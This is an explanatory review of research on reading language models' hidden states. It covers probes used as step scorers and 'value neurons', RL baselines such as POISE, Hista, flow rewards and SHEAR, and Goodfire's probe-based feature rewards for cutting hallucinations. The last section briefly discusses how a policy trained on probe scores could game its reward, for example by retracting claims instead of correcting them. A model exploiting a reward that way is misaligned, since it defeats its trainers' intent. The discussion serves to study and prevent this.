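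The predictions were modestly accurate, with an AUC that averaged 0.67 across four models and two tests when Xu and colleagues used the best amount of pruning. A linear probe on the whole hidden state averaged 0.60, and question length alone averaged 0.62. The value probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8 at the end of the finished answer.

### Dopamine neurons and guided search

In animals, dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Xu and colleagues looked for something similar by training a second probe to predict the temporal-difference error of each paragraph. They estimated the value before and after the paragraph by sampling continuations, much as Math-Shepherd does, and used the difference as the target. They call the second probe's most heavily weighted inputs "dopamine neurons".

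They kept only paragraphs where the estimated value changed by more than 0.3. Some filter like this is sensible because sampled estimates are noisy. If each estimate came from eight continuations and the true chance of success stayed at one half, the estimates before and after a paragraph would still differ by more than 0.3 about 21 percent of the time. With 16 continuations, which *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* uses to recheck some steps, this would happen about 11 percent of the time.

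Even with the filter, the probe's predictions had an average rank correlation of only 0.281 with the estimated changes, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This average covers all layers of one model, and the best layer may do considerably better. Xu and colleagues also show examples in which a single number in the hidden state rises at a key result in the solution and falls at a mistake, but these examples don't show how often the pattern holds.

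To use the probe as a PRM, they had the policy write four candidates for each paragraph and continue from the one with the highest predicted error, meaning the largest improvement. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The averages cover three models, two of which have their own columns.

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average of three |
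|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely token each time | 67.0 | 47.3 | 61.3 |
| Random candidate | 74.8 | 46.3 | 66.1 |
| Majority vote | 76.0 | 54.2 | 65.0 |
| Implicit PRM | 74.8 | 45.8 | 63.5 |
| P(True) | 76.0 | 47.2 | 67.3 |
| Dopamine probe | 82.7 | 54.6 | 72.3 |

The dopamine probe had the best average by five points, but it was not compared with its most natural competitor, a separately trained PRM. The implicit PRM here was only the difference between a model's log-probabilities before and after reinforcement learning, whereas Yuan and colleagues had trained theirs on labelled solutions. None of the baselines learned from labelled steps, so some of the probe's lead may come from its labels rather than the hidden states.

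Some of the baseline results are also strange. On the third model, majority voting solved 64.8 percent of problems, while choosing paragraphs at random solved 77.3 percent. Voting usually helps, so a gap of more than 12 points suggests that the methods differed in some other way or that the results are noisy. On Llama, the probe beat voting by only 0.4 points.

Xu and colleagues trained and tested their probes on MATH500, using 80 percent of the data for training, but they don't say whether the guided search used only the remaining problems. If it used all 500, the probe had already seen most of them. A test on GSM8K avoids this possible overlap. With the probe trained on MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B solved 94.4 percent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 92.8 percent with the implicit PRM and 90.7 percent with random choice. The advantage was smaller than on MATH500, but it can't come from remembering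 the problems.

The search also doesn't show that predicting changes is better than predicting values. All four candidates continue the same text, so the value before the new paragraph is the same for each. The candidate with the largest improvement therefore also has the highest new value, and a perfect change probe and a perfect value probe would always choose the same candidate. Changes may be easier for a small probe to predict, since it doesn't have to learn how hard each problem is, but Xu and colleagues did not include the value probe among their baselines.

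### Removing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needs its value neurons by setting 1 percent of the numbers in one layer's hidden states to zero while the model worked on MATH500 problems. The unmodified model solved 75.2 percent of them.

| Layer | Value neurons set to zero | Random numbers set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 |
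| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 |

The selected numbers clearly matter much more than random ones, but it is less clear that they matter because they represent value. Accuracy of 1.2 percent could mean that the model had lost its estimate of which steps were promising, or that the change had broken the model more generally. Changing any numbers that many later calculations depend on would produce the same result, whatever those numbers represent.

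Some positions in a hidden state regularly have very large values, and setting those to zero might be especially disruptive. In layer 2, Xu and colleagues compared the value neurons with several kinds of unusual position or weight identified in earlier research. Accuracy was 76.0 percent after removing positions with "massive activations", 65.8 percent after the most damaging of these controls, and 37.0 percent after removing the value neurons. These controls cover only layer 2, but the largest drop in accuracy was in layer 5.

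Xu and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary. They say that large activations could still explain some of the effect, and that a probe trained on different sampled answers may pick different neurons. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication that improved their understanding of the results.

### How step probes compare with process reward models

Step probes and PRMs have the same uses in best-of-N and search, and they can learn from the same labels. A judge can mark each step, sampled continuations can be used to estimate its value, or every step can be labelled by whether the final answer is correct. A probe still needs labels, though Ni and colleagues needed far fewer labelled solutions than most of the PRMs they tested.

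A PRM and a probe differ mainly in their input. The PRM reads the text and can apply knowledge that the policy lacks, while the probe reads the policy's internal state and can detect uncertainty that the text doesn't express. Ni and colleagues tested whether combining the two helps by fitting a simple classifier to both scores. On MATH, the PRM trained on human labels had a PR-AUC of 0.586 by itself and 0.613 when combined with the probe. They also tried using the PRM only when the probe scored a step as uncertain, which skipped 56 percent of the PRM's evaluations on MATH without lowering its score.

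ReProbe saves less time than the difference in size suggests. It took 13 or 14 seconds to score 500 solutions, not counting the time to write them, while the two Qwen PRMs took 34 and 37 seconds. Some other PRMs took more than five minutes, though Ni and colleagues attribute part of the variation among PRMs to how efficiently their developers wrote the software.

A PRM can score text from any model, but ReProbe, like SWIFT, works only with the model it was trained for. Training ReProbe for another model takes about four GPU-hours, plus the cost of labels, which Ni and colleagues give as about $200 in one place and over $2,000 in another. Further training of the same model can also make a probe out of date. Xu and colleagues compared the value neurons of Qwen2.5-7B before and after reinforcement learning. When they selected 1 percent of the positions in each hidden state, the two sets shared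 about 16 of 36 positions, far more than chance would produce. They expect their probes may need retraining whenever the policy changes substantially.

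## Value baselines and credit assignment from hidden states, 2025 and 2026

Between October 2025 and June 2026, five research groups used hidden states in reinforcement learning. All five methods still train the model to maximize a verifiable reward or the score from an ordinary reward model. They use the hidden states to help determine how strongly each answer or token should affect the update.

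### Baselines and added rewards

Training can subtract a hidden-state score from the reward R as a baseline B, or add it to R as an extra reward S. The multiplier in the policy-gradient update is then R − B or R + S, respectively.

A baseline B that doesn't depend on the sampled answer averages out, so the best policy stays the same however inaccurate B is. Because S depends on the answer, adding it to the reward R means that training maximises the average of R + S, and the best policy for that sum may not be the best policy for R.

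Suppose a prompt has a right answer with reward 1 and a wrong answer with reward 0. Subtracting a baseline of 0.6 from both gives 0.4 and −0.6, so the right answer still leads by 1. But if S adds 0.1 to the right answer's reward and 1.3 to the wrong answer's, the totals are 1.1 and 1.3, and training favours the wrong answer.

One safe kind of added reward gives every answer to a prompt the same total. Rewarding each step for the change it makes in a value estimate would do this if the rule sets the estimate after the last step to zero. The changes then add up to minus the initial estimate, which is the same for every answer to that prompt.

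### The cost of group averages and critics

GRPO's baseline is the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt, which is accurate only if the group is large. On a prompt that the policy solves half the time, an average of eight rewards has a typical error of about 0.18, while a single reward is always off by 0.5. But with a fixed budget, sampling more answers to one prompt leaves fewer answers for other prompts.

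Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, work out what that costs. If each update uses K answers, with m answers per prompt, its variance is

(W + m × D) / K

W is the average variance among gradients from answers to the same prompt. D is the variance between prompts, which is large when prompts come from different subjects and their gradients point in different directions. Going from two answers per prompt to eight leaves the W term unchanged and quadruples the D term.

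The formula holds the baseline fixed, so it covers only one side of the trade-off. Choi and colleagues tested that side on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model by comparing eight answers per prompt with one, using the same precomputed baselines for both. The estimated gradient variance was higher with eight answers at every training step, and the gap was wider when the prompts covered many subjects than when they were all mathematics.

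PPO avoids groups, but its separate value model, or critic, roughly doubles the cost of training.

### What the POISE probe reads

Choi and colleagues first published POISE (Policy Optimization with Internal State Value Estimation) in May 2026. It replaces the critic with a linear probe on the policy's hidden states. Xu and colleagues had also estimated value from a policy's hidden states, through their "value neurons", but they used their probes to guide search rather than to train the policy.

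For Qwen3-4B, the probe uses hidden states from layer 19, averaged separately over the last ten tokens of the prompt and the last ten tokens of the reasoning. It also uses three averages of token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about each next token. These inputs total 5,123 numbers, all from a pass through the policy that training already needs.

The probe predicts the policy's success rate on the prompt. POISE samples two answers to each prompt and uses the reward of each as the training target for the inputs from the other. A single reward of 0 or 1 is a noisy target, but the success rate is still the prediction with the lowest average squared error. Using the other answer's reward also keeps the probe from learning to predict the reward of the specific answer its inputs come from.

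The next table compares inputs for predicting the success rate over eight answers. The error is the average absolute difference between the predicted and measured rates.

| Input | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt hidden states | 0.234 | 0.569 |
| Reasoning hidden states | 0.132 | 0.821 |
| Entropy | 0.152 | 0.780 |
| Answer length | 0.251 | 0.494 |
| Hidden states and entropy | 0.124 | 0.834 |

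A prompt's difficulty is much easier to predict from the end of one attempt than from the prompt itself. A good baseline should therefore use the reasoning, but that reasoning is part of the sampled answer.

### Why an answer can't supply its own baseline

If the baseline B(x, y) depends on the answer, its average contribution to the update is

Σ B(x, y) × π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ B(x, y) × ∇π(y | x)

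where both sums run over all possible answers y. The sum is zero when B is the same for every answer. When B varies with the answer, the sum points in the direction that raises the policy's average B. The update subtracts it, so training pushes the policy towards answers for which the probe predicts a *low* value. The effective reward is R − B(x, y), which is the opposite mistake from training a policy to raise a probe's score.

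For example, suppose the policy is right half the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the baseline is a probe that reads each answer and predicts 0.9 for right ones and 0.1 for wrong ones, the advantages are 0.1 and −0.1. A constant baseline of 0.5 would give 0.5 and −0.5, so the probe removes four-fifths of the learning signal. A probe that judged answers perfectly would remove all of it.

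A probe that measures only confidence would cause a different problem. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, and the probe gives 0.9 to a confident right answer and 0.5 to a hesitant one, their advantages are 0.1 and 0.5, so training favours hesitation.

### The two-answer fix

POISE predicts the baseline for each of two answers from the probe's inputs for the other. The policy samples the answers independently, so neither affects its own baseline. For example, if the first answer is right and the second is wrong, and the probe predicts 0.7 from the first and 0.6 from the second, then the baseline is 0.6 for the first answer and 0.7 for the second.

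| Answer | Reward | Baseline, from the other answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 |

Both baselines estimate the same success rate, and they differ only because the probe is imperfect. The advantages don't have to add up to zero.

RLOO, an existing method, uses the other answer's actual reward as the baseline. Here that would give advantages of 1 and −1. If both answers were right, RLOO would give both an advantage of 0, so the pair would contribute nothing to training, whereas POISE would give 0.4 and 0.3. On a prompt that the model answers correctly half the time, the average squared advantage is 0.5 with two-answer RLOO and 0.25 with a perfect baseline.

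POISE computes the baselines for a batch before it updates the probe on that batch, because otherwise an answer's own reward could influence its baseline through the probe's weights. Each update also uses a store of recent examples so that the probe keeps up with the policy. Training uses RLOO's baseline for the first 16 steps, while the store fills.

### POISE's results

Choi and colleagues trained two models on 92,000 prompts in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and reading tables. They used one probe for mathematics, another for code and a third for everything else. They mainly compared their method with DAPO, a refined version of GRPO that skips prompts whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong. The table gives average scores on 17 benchmarks.

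| Method | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 50.16 | 34.79 |
| RLOO | 2 | 56.42 | 48.32 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.75 | 47.96 |
| PPO | 1 | 57.24 | 49.33 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10 | 49.92 |

POISE and DAPO both used 512 answers per update, but POISE spread them over 256 prompts and DAPO over 64. RLOO did about as well as DAPO despite its crude baseline, which supports the argument for using more prompts. POISE scored about 1.6 points higher than RLOO, probably because of its probe, since both methods sample the same number of answers per prompt.

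POISE's average lead over DAPO is spread unevenly across benchmarks. On Qwen3-4B, nearly half of it comes from LiveCodeBench, a programming test on which POISE scored 35.1 and DAPO 24.7. POISE's whole lead over PPO on that model comes from two logic benchmarks, and PPO did slightly better on the other 15 taken together. POISE's clearest advantage over PPO is that it matches PPO's results without a second large model.

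A separate experiment trained Qwen3-4B only on mathematics and tested it on seven sets of competition problems. POISE averaged 50.1 percent and PPO averaged 49.3 percent. A version that used only the prompt averaged 47.5 percent. When the probe predicted each baseline from the answer's own inputs, the average was 40.7 percent.

The 9.4-point gap fits the theory, but the two versions differed in more than the two-answer fix. The version without the fix sampled one answer per prompt and covered twice as many prompts, which should have helped it. It also had no second answer whose reward could train the probe. If the probe was trained on each answer's own reward instead, it would have cancelled even more of the signal.

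Choi and colleagues also compared the probe with critics on four models and five datasets. The probe had a smaller error in 16 of the 20 comparisons and a higher correlation in 18. On GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, the probe's correlations ranged from 0.62 to 0.84. However, the test favoured the probe because these critics took only the prompt as input, and training them meant updating a whole language model, or an adapter for GPT-OSS-120B, with just 4,096 examples.

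Choi and colleagues checked POISE's error and correlation every 40 steps on Qwen3-4B and found that both stayed steady, so updating the probe throughout training seems to keep it from going out of date. But POISE estimates only one value per prompt and gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

### Values from neighbouring answers

The value of a partial answer may be far from the average for its prompt. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents Hista, a method that estimates this value without a critic or a trained probe. Hista finds similar partial answers to the same prompt and bases its estimate on how they turned out.

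Hista first shortens each answer's sequence of last-layer hidden states by taking a moving average and keeping one vector per interval. It then compares partial answers by their sequences of vectors. For each vector in the longer sequence, it finds the distance to the nearest vector in the shorter one, and it adds these distances up to get a total d. The value estimate uses the k closest partial answers:

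V = Σ (rᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ (1 / dᵢ)

where rᵢ is the final reward of the answer to which neighbour i belongs. Suppose the three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4, and only the nearest ended in a right answer. Their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so V is 1/1.75, or 0.57. A plain average would be 0.33.

A second method, Numca, groups partial solutions that have produced the same numbers so far and averages their final rewards, without using hidden states. This suits arithmetic, but other tasks produce few numbers to group by.

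To test the estimates, Chen and colleagues took partial answers by Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and measured their true values by sampling 20 continuations of each. The table shows the average absolute error. Every method in the first four rows used 40 answers per prompt.

| Estimate | Number-heavy maths | Other maths | Science | General | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.215 | 0.202 | 0.157 |
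| PPO critic | 0.159 | 0.187 | 0.198 | 0.185 | 0.144 |
| Numca | 0.132 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.154 |
| Hista | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.173 | 0.157 | 0.119 |
| Two sampled continuations | 0.133 | 0.160 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.113 |

Hista is about as accurate as sampling two continuations from every partial answer, which would take far too much compute during training. The remaining errors come partly from noise in the measured values. When the true value is one half, an estimate from 20 continuations is off by about 0.09 on average.

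The PPO critic did only slightly better than the group average, even after training on the same answers used to test it. For a smaller model, Chen and colleagues found that the critic's predictions clustered tightly around that average. Although a critic can give each token a separate value, this one mostly learned how hard each prompt was.

Adding Hista to existing algorithms raised the average benchmark score by 0.2 to 2.3 points in 19 of 21 comparisons, on models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. With DAPO, for example, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 53.1 to 53.6 and Qwen3-8B from 60.7 to 62.2. The average fell from 37.9 to 37.7 on Qwen2.5-1.5B with GSPO, an algorithm that treats the whole answer as one unit, and from 46.3 to 45.9 on Qwen3-1.7B with DAPO. Chen and colleagues attribute the first drop to a conflict with GSPO's design and the second mainly to chance. Chance could also explain some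 of the smaller gains, but probably not gains in 19 of 21 comparisons.

Hista's baseline for a token must also be independent of that token and everything after it, though it may depend on the text before it. Chen and colleagues describe comparing each partial answer with every other partial answer to the same prompt. Unless their software leaves out later parts of the same answer, the answer's own reward can enter its baseline.

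GRPO and Numca both include an answer's own reward in its baseline. In GRPO, with a group of eight, this only multiplies every advantage by 7/8. The effect varies more in Numca. If only one answer has produced a particular set of numbers, its baseline at that point equals its own reward, so its advantage there is zero.

### Flow rewards

*RLFR* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, October 2025) adds a "flow reward" for each token, based on how closely the token's hidden state resembles those in good solutions. This method is unrelated to the feature reward of Prasad and colleagues, which is also called RLFR.

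The method uses flow matching, a technique for training image generators. A small network learns to move random noise towards hidden states from a reference collection. For a hidden state h and a noise vector ε, training mixes the two:

hₜ = (1 − t) × ε + t × h

where t runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The straight path from ε to h has the constant velocity h − ε. The network v sees only the mixture and t, and tries to predict that velocity. Its squared error is the velocity deviation:

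deviation = ‖v(hₜ, t) − (h − ε)‖²

The network makes good predictions for hidden states like those in its training data and worse ones for unusual states. In the simplest case, every reference state is the same vector c. The best possible network then has a deviation of exactly

‖h − c‖² / (1 − t)²

With t = 0.8, a state at distance 1 from c has a deviation of 25, and one at distance 2 has 100. In this case the flow reward is close to CLUE's distance to the average successful solution. A real reference collection has many clusters, and the network can learn them all, so a state near any one of them can have a small deviation even if it is far from the average.

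Zhang and colleagues first train the flow network on existing mathematics solutions. During reinforcement learning, they keep updating it with the policy's own correct answers. They read layers a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way up the model and rescale the deviations within each answer to run from −1 to 1. If d is a token's rescaled deviation, then

flow reward = −0.01 × d if d is above 0.6 or below −0.6, and 0 otherwise

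The advantage for token k is the ordinary GRPO advantage plus the flow rewards of token k and all later tokens. Suppose the last three tokens have rescaled deviations of 0.9, −0.7 and 0.2. Their flow rewards are −0.009, 0.007 and 0, which lowers the advantage of the first of the three by 0.002.

These amounts are tiny, but they add up. In a group where half the answers are right, a right answer has a GRPO advantage of 1. If 100 more of an answer's later tokens have strongly negative flow rewards than strongly positive ones, the sum of those rewards could cancel most or all of that advantage. The sum also differs between answers to the same prompt, so flow rewards can change which policy is best.

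Zhang and colleagues want some of this change, because they observed that parts of wrong solutions have hidden states close to those of right ones, and they think training should penalise these parts less. But an unusual step in a right solution can also have a large deviation. They found that the method favoured mathematical tokens such as "sqrt", "times" and "area", and penalised words such as "need", "determine" and "understand". Some of the effect may therefore be on writing style.

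The table gives average accuracy with and without flow rewards. The first three rows are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and the last two are averages over six image-reasoning benchmarks.

| Starting model | Verifiable reward only | With flow reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.8 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42.5 | 44.1 |
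| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 47.7 | 49.7 |

The large gain on Llama starts from a very low score. About half of the gain comes from four more correct answers on two AIME tests, where the models answered each problem only once.

In tests on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the flow reward improved results only when the method included both initial training on existing solutions and updates during training. Ordinary training, without the flow reward, averaged 46.8 percent on the four mathematics benchmarks involving images, and the full method averaged 49.2. Removing the initial training lowered the average to 45.6, below ordinary training, and removing the updates lowered it to 46.8, the same as ordinary training.

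The flow network also takes a neighbouring token's hidden state as input. The full method uses the next token's state, and switching to the previous token's lowered the average to 45.8. An inaccurate baseline would mainly have made training noisier.

### Wasserstein distance between right and wrong answers

SHEAR (Span-level Hidden state Enabled Advantage Reweighting) also gives tokens different amounts of credit, but it multiplies the advantage instead of adding to it. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (Chen, He and colleagues, April 2026) introduced the method. Its team is different from the one that developed Hista.

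SHEAR assumes that a wrong answer often begins with sound reasoning, so its early hidden states should resemble those of right answers to the same problem, and its later ones should differ. The method uses the size of this difference to determine where to concentrate the update.

1. Sample a group of answers and separate the right ones from the wrong ones.
2. Divide each answer into overlapping spans of 100 tokens, with a new span starting every 25 tokens.
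3. Measure the Wasserstein distance from each span's last-layer hidden states to those of every span in the opposite group, and keep the smallest distance.
4. Give each token the largest distance among the spans that contain it, divided by the average length of the group's hidden-state vectors. This is the token's weight ω.
5. Multiply the answer's GRPO advantage by ω.

The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance needed to turn one set of points into another. For two spans with n tokens each, it is

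W = smallest possible (1/n) × Σ ‖hᵢ − gᵢ‖

where the choice is how to pair each hidden state h in one span with a hidden state g in the other. Suppose hidden states were single numbers, and two spans contained {0, 4} and {1, 3}. The best pairing is 0 with 1 and 4 with 3, so the distance is 1. Both spans have an average of 2, so comparing averages would show no difference. The software uses a fast approximation of this distance.

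SHEAR uses the smallest distance to the opposite group, so a span gets a large weight only if nothing in that group resembles it. This allows for different ways of solving a problem. The weights are never negative, so unlike a flow reward, SHEAR can't turn a right answer's advantage negative. It can still change what the policy learns, because the weights depend on the answer and don't average out as a baseline does. For example, an unusual but valid step in a wrong answer gets a larger penalty.

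To test whether the distance tracks the quality of reasoning, Chen and colleagues cut solutions short at many points and had Qwen2.5-Math-7B complete each one 16 times. Averaged by position, the success rate fell and the distance rose as solutions went on, with a rank correlation of −0.96. Much of that correlation is probably due to position alone, because among partial solutions of similar length it was only −0.055 early on and −0.225 later. Changes within a single solution gave better evidence, with a correlation of −0.42 at points where the measured success rate changed.

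Chen and colleagues also prove that the expected distance is larger after two answers diverge than before, provided the true difference exceeds twice a noise term. For spans of n tokens and hidden states with d numbers, that term is proportional to n^(−1/d). With n = 100 and d = 3,584, as in this Qwen model, n^(−1/d) is 0.999, so longer spans hardly reduce the noise term. Unless the hidden states effectively vary along far fewer dimensions, the theorem guarantees little for spans of this size, and the case for SHEAR depends on experiments.

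The next table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks over three training runs. "Entropy" adjusts token advantages by the policy's uncertainty, and "PRM" adjusts them by the step scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

| Starting model | GRPO | Entropy | PRM | SHEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 49.5 | 49.6 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.7 | 25.1 | 25.1 | 26.2 |
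| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.4 | 46.3 | 41.2 | 46.9 |

SHEAR had the highest average score on all three models and needed no step labels. On the 14-billion-parameter model, training with the process reward model gave worse results than ordinary GRPO. Chen and colleagues suggest that the reward model's scores became less reliable as the policy's solutions grew less like those the reward model was trained on. SHEAR avoids this problem because it uses the policy's current answers to recompute its distances. In code generation, SHEAR's gains over GRPO were smaller, between 0.6 and 1.1 points.

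All these scores are biased upward because Chen and colleagues tested each run every five steps on the same benchmarks and reported its best average. They did this for every method, but picking the best of many checkpoints favours methods whose scores fluctuate more.

Wasserstein distance may not be essential, since two other measures that compare whole sets of hidden states worked nearly as well. Using only the angle between the spans' average hidden states gave 48.4 percent, slightly below GRPO's 48.8 in the same experiment. This measure ignores both the distance between the averages and the spread of states around them, so the test doesn't show which of the two matters. SHEAR added between 7 and 16 percent to training time.

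### Smoothing rewards with the reward model's hidden states

The four methods so far suit tasks with checkable answers. For open-ended requests, an ordinary reward model scores each answer, and its scores are noisy. Representation-aware advantage estimation (Li and colleagues, June 2026) uses the reward model's hidden states to correct these scores. If two answers have similar hidden states but very different scores, the method moves the scores closer together.

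For each pair of sampled answers, the similarity K is close to 1 when the last-token hidden states z nearly match and approaches 0 as they move apart:

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / 2s²)

Here s sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The smoothed rewards r̃ are the numbers that minimise

Σᵢ (r̃ᵢ − rᵢ)² + λ Σ Kᵢⱼ (r̃ᵢ − r̃ⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over pairs of answers. The first term keeps each reward near its original value, and the second pulls similar answers together. Setting the derivative to zero gives a direct solution:

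r̃ = (I + λL)⁻¹ r

I is the identity matrix. L's off-diagonal entry in row i, column j is −Kᵢⱼ, and each diagonal entry is the sum of that answer's similarities to the others. Solving this takes less than a millisecond for a group of eight answers.

Suppose λ is 1, and answers A and B have almost the same hidden state but rewards of 4 and 0. Answer C has a hidden state unlike either of theirs and a reward of 1.

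| Answer | Original reward | Smoothed reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2.67 |
| B | 0 | 1.33 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Smoothing always preserves the total, which is 5 here, so the group average that GRPO uses as its baseline doesn't change. The individual rewards do change, and B now ranks above C, so training may favour a different answer.

The correction to each reward depends on the answer's own hidden state, so the method isn't a control variate in the usual sense of a correction that reduces noise without changing the average update, though Li and colleagues call it a structured control variate. The method usually preserves the original order, reversing an average of 6.25 percent of pairs in 120 groups.

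Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with a reward model from the Skywork family. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a GPT-4 model prefers the trained model's answers to those of a fixed competitor. On MT-Bench, a GPT-4 model scores the answers out of ten.

| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 33.4 | 7.59 |
| GRPO | 51.5 | 35.9 | 7.84 |
| GRPO with smoothed rewards | 57.8 | 44.2 | 7.85 |

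In one comparison, Li and colleagues moved every reward in a group towards the group's average by the same fraction, which they varied from 10 to 70 percent between runs. GRPO divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which shrinks by the same fraction, so the change cancels out and these runs should have differed from ordinary GRPO almost entirely by chance. Li and colleagues instead interpret the lower scores at high fractions as a loss of useful differences between answers. The runs' AlpacaEval scores ranged from 34.0 to 36.1, which gives a rough idea of the noise in these results. The gain of 8.3 points from smoothing by hidden states is much larger than that 2.1-point spread.

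The gain appears to come from the hidden states. When Li and colleagues measured similarity by rewards alone, the results were about the same as with ordinary GRPO. The AlpacaEval gain also varied with the reward model, from 8.3 points with Skywork's Llama-based model to 4.7 with Eurus-RM-7B. The distance between two answers' hidden states correlated with the gap between their rewards at 0.87 in the Skywork model and 0.71 in Eurus-RM-7B.

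## Probe scores as the training reward, 2026

In February 2026, Prasad and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, published a method that uses probe scores, which they call feature rewards, as the main reward in reinforcement learning. Macijauskas had trained a policy on a probe's output in 2023, but only on yes-or-no questions that already had labels. Prasad and colleagues wanted to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact. No simple program can check a long factual answer, and a person or a model with web search needs time and money to check each claim. A probe that predicted the result of the search could save most of that time and money.

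A reward, unlike a baseline, changes what the policy learns. Training with feature rewards teaches the policy to write text that the probes score highly, so these rewards work only if the probes stay accurate on that text.

### From labelled claims to a reward

The policy was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. The prompts came from LongFact++, a set of about 20,000 questions that call for long, detailed answers in fields such as biography, medicine and law.

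1. Gemma writes answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picks out the claims that could be false, searches the web and marks each claim as supported or hallucinated.
2. Two probes learn from these labels. A localization probe marks where each claim begins and ends, and a classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination.
3. When the classification probe flags a claim, the policy receives a new prompt about it. The policy chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short response that does so.
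4. Two further probes score the response. One estimates whether a retraction has dealt with the error, and the other does the same for a correction. Gemini graded sample responses to provide their training labels.
5. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. Training ran for 360 steps.

Retractions and corrections need separate probes because they have different standards. A good retraction only has to identify the doubtful claim and admit uncertainty, while a good correction must also supply a true replacement. Since retracting is easier, a policy could get most of its reward by retracting. Prasad and colleagues therefore added an adjustable term that pushed the policy towards 60 corrections for every 40 retractions.

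The probes judge only whether the response resolves the error, so the full reward has two more factors:

reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

The original Gemma judges legibility and relevance by reading the text. If all three factors run from 0 to 1, a fully legible and relevant response with a probe score of 0.8 gets a reward of 0.8. A garbled response with a probe score of 0.99 but a legibility of 0.1 gets at most 0.099. Text with a misleadingly high probe score therefore gets little reward unless it is also readable and on topic.

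All four probes are attention-based. On held-out data, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94. Its task is harder in actual use because it reads the trained policy's hidden states and relies on the localization probe to find the claims. Under those conditions, with corrections inserted into the answers, 85 percent of the claims the classification probe flagged were hallucinations, and it detected 56 percent of all hallucinations.

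### What makes up the 58 percent

The complete system produced 58 percent fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. For each flagged claim, it sampled 32 responses, used a vote among them to decide whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and kept the highest-scoring response that took the winning action. Prasad and colleagues divide the reduction into three parts.

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
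|---|---|
| The policy makes fewer false claims | 10 |
| Corrections and retractions in the answer improve what follows | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the flagged errors | 13 |
| Total | 58 |

Only the first part of the reduction comes from the trained model itself. Even when run without probes, the new policy would produce about 10 percent fewer hallucinations.

The largest part of the improvement comes from inserting each response into the answer while the policy is still writing it. This keeps later sentences from building on the error, and the policy may write more carefully once its own retractions are in its context. Answers with inserted responses contained 59.1 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so some of the improvement comes from making slightly fewer claims.

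Much of this second effect needs no reinforcement learning. The original Gemma hallucinated about 31 percent less when the same probes flagged its claims and its own responses were inserted. In an article on Goodfire's website, Prasad and colleagues put the in-context part of that reduction at 24.9 points. Using probes as monitors could therefore provide roughly half of the headline figure, and feature-reward training and best-of-32 together provided the rest.

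The third part is small because the probes missed many hallucinations and the policy mishandled many of those they caught. The probes caught 56 percent of the hallucinations the policy still produced. Of these, as graded by Gemini, the policy corrected 22 percent, properly retracted 36 percent and mishandled the other 42 percent. It therefore corrected or properly retracted about a third of all the hallucinations it still produced.

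### Cost, and the comparison with Gemma as a judge

Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost Prasad and colleagues about $3,818. They estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064, or about 90 times as much. The $3,818 appears to exclude the cost of the Gemini labels used to train the probes. The article on Goodfire's website gives a lower figure, roughly $2,500 for about 360 steps, without explaining the difference.

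A simpler alternative is to have Gemma grade the responses in words, on a scale of 1 to 10. Prasad and colleagues compared the two scorers on best-of-N, using up to 256 responses from the original Gemma to each hallucination. Choosing by probe score resolved more errors as N grew, while choosing by Gemma's grades helped only slightly. At N = 256, the probes were ahead by nearly 15 percentage points.

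Prasad and colleagues conclude that Gemma's hidden states contain a ranking of the responses that the model can't put into words. That may be true, but the probes were also trained on Gemini's labels, which drew on web search, and the Gemma judge was not. Comparing the probes with a Gemma judge fine-tuned on the same labels would show how much of the 15 points comes from reading hidden states.

### Checks for side effects

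Without inserted responses, the trained policy made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original model made 63.6, so the drop in hallucinations didn't come from making fewer claims. When Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, it preferred the trained policy's answer 50.9 percent of the time.

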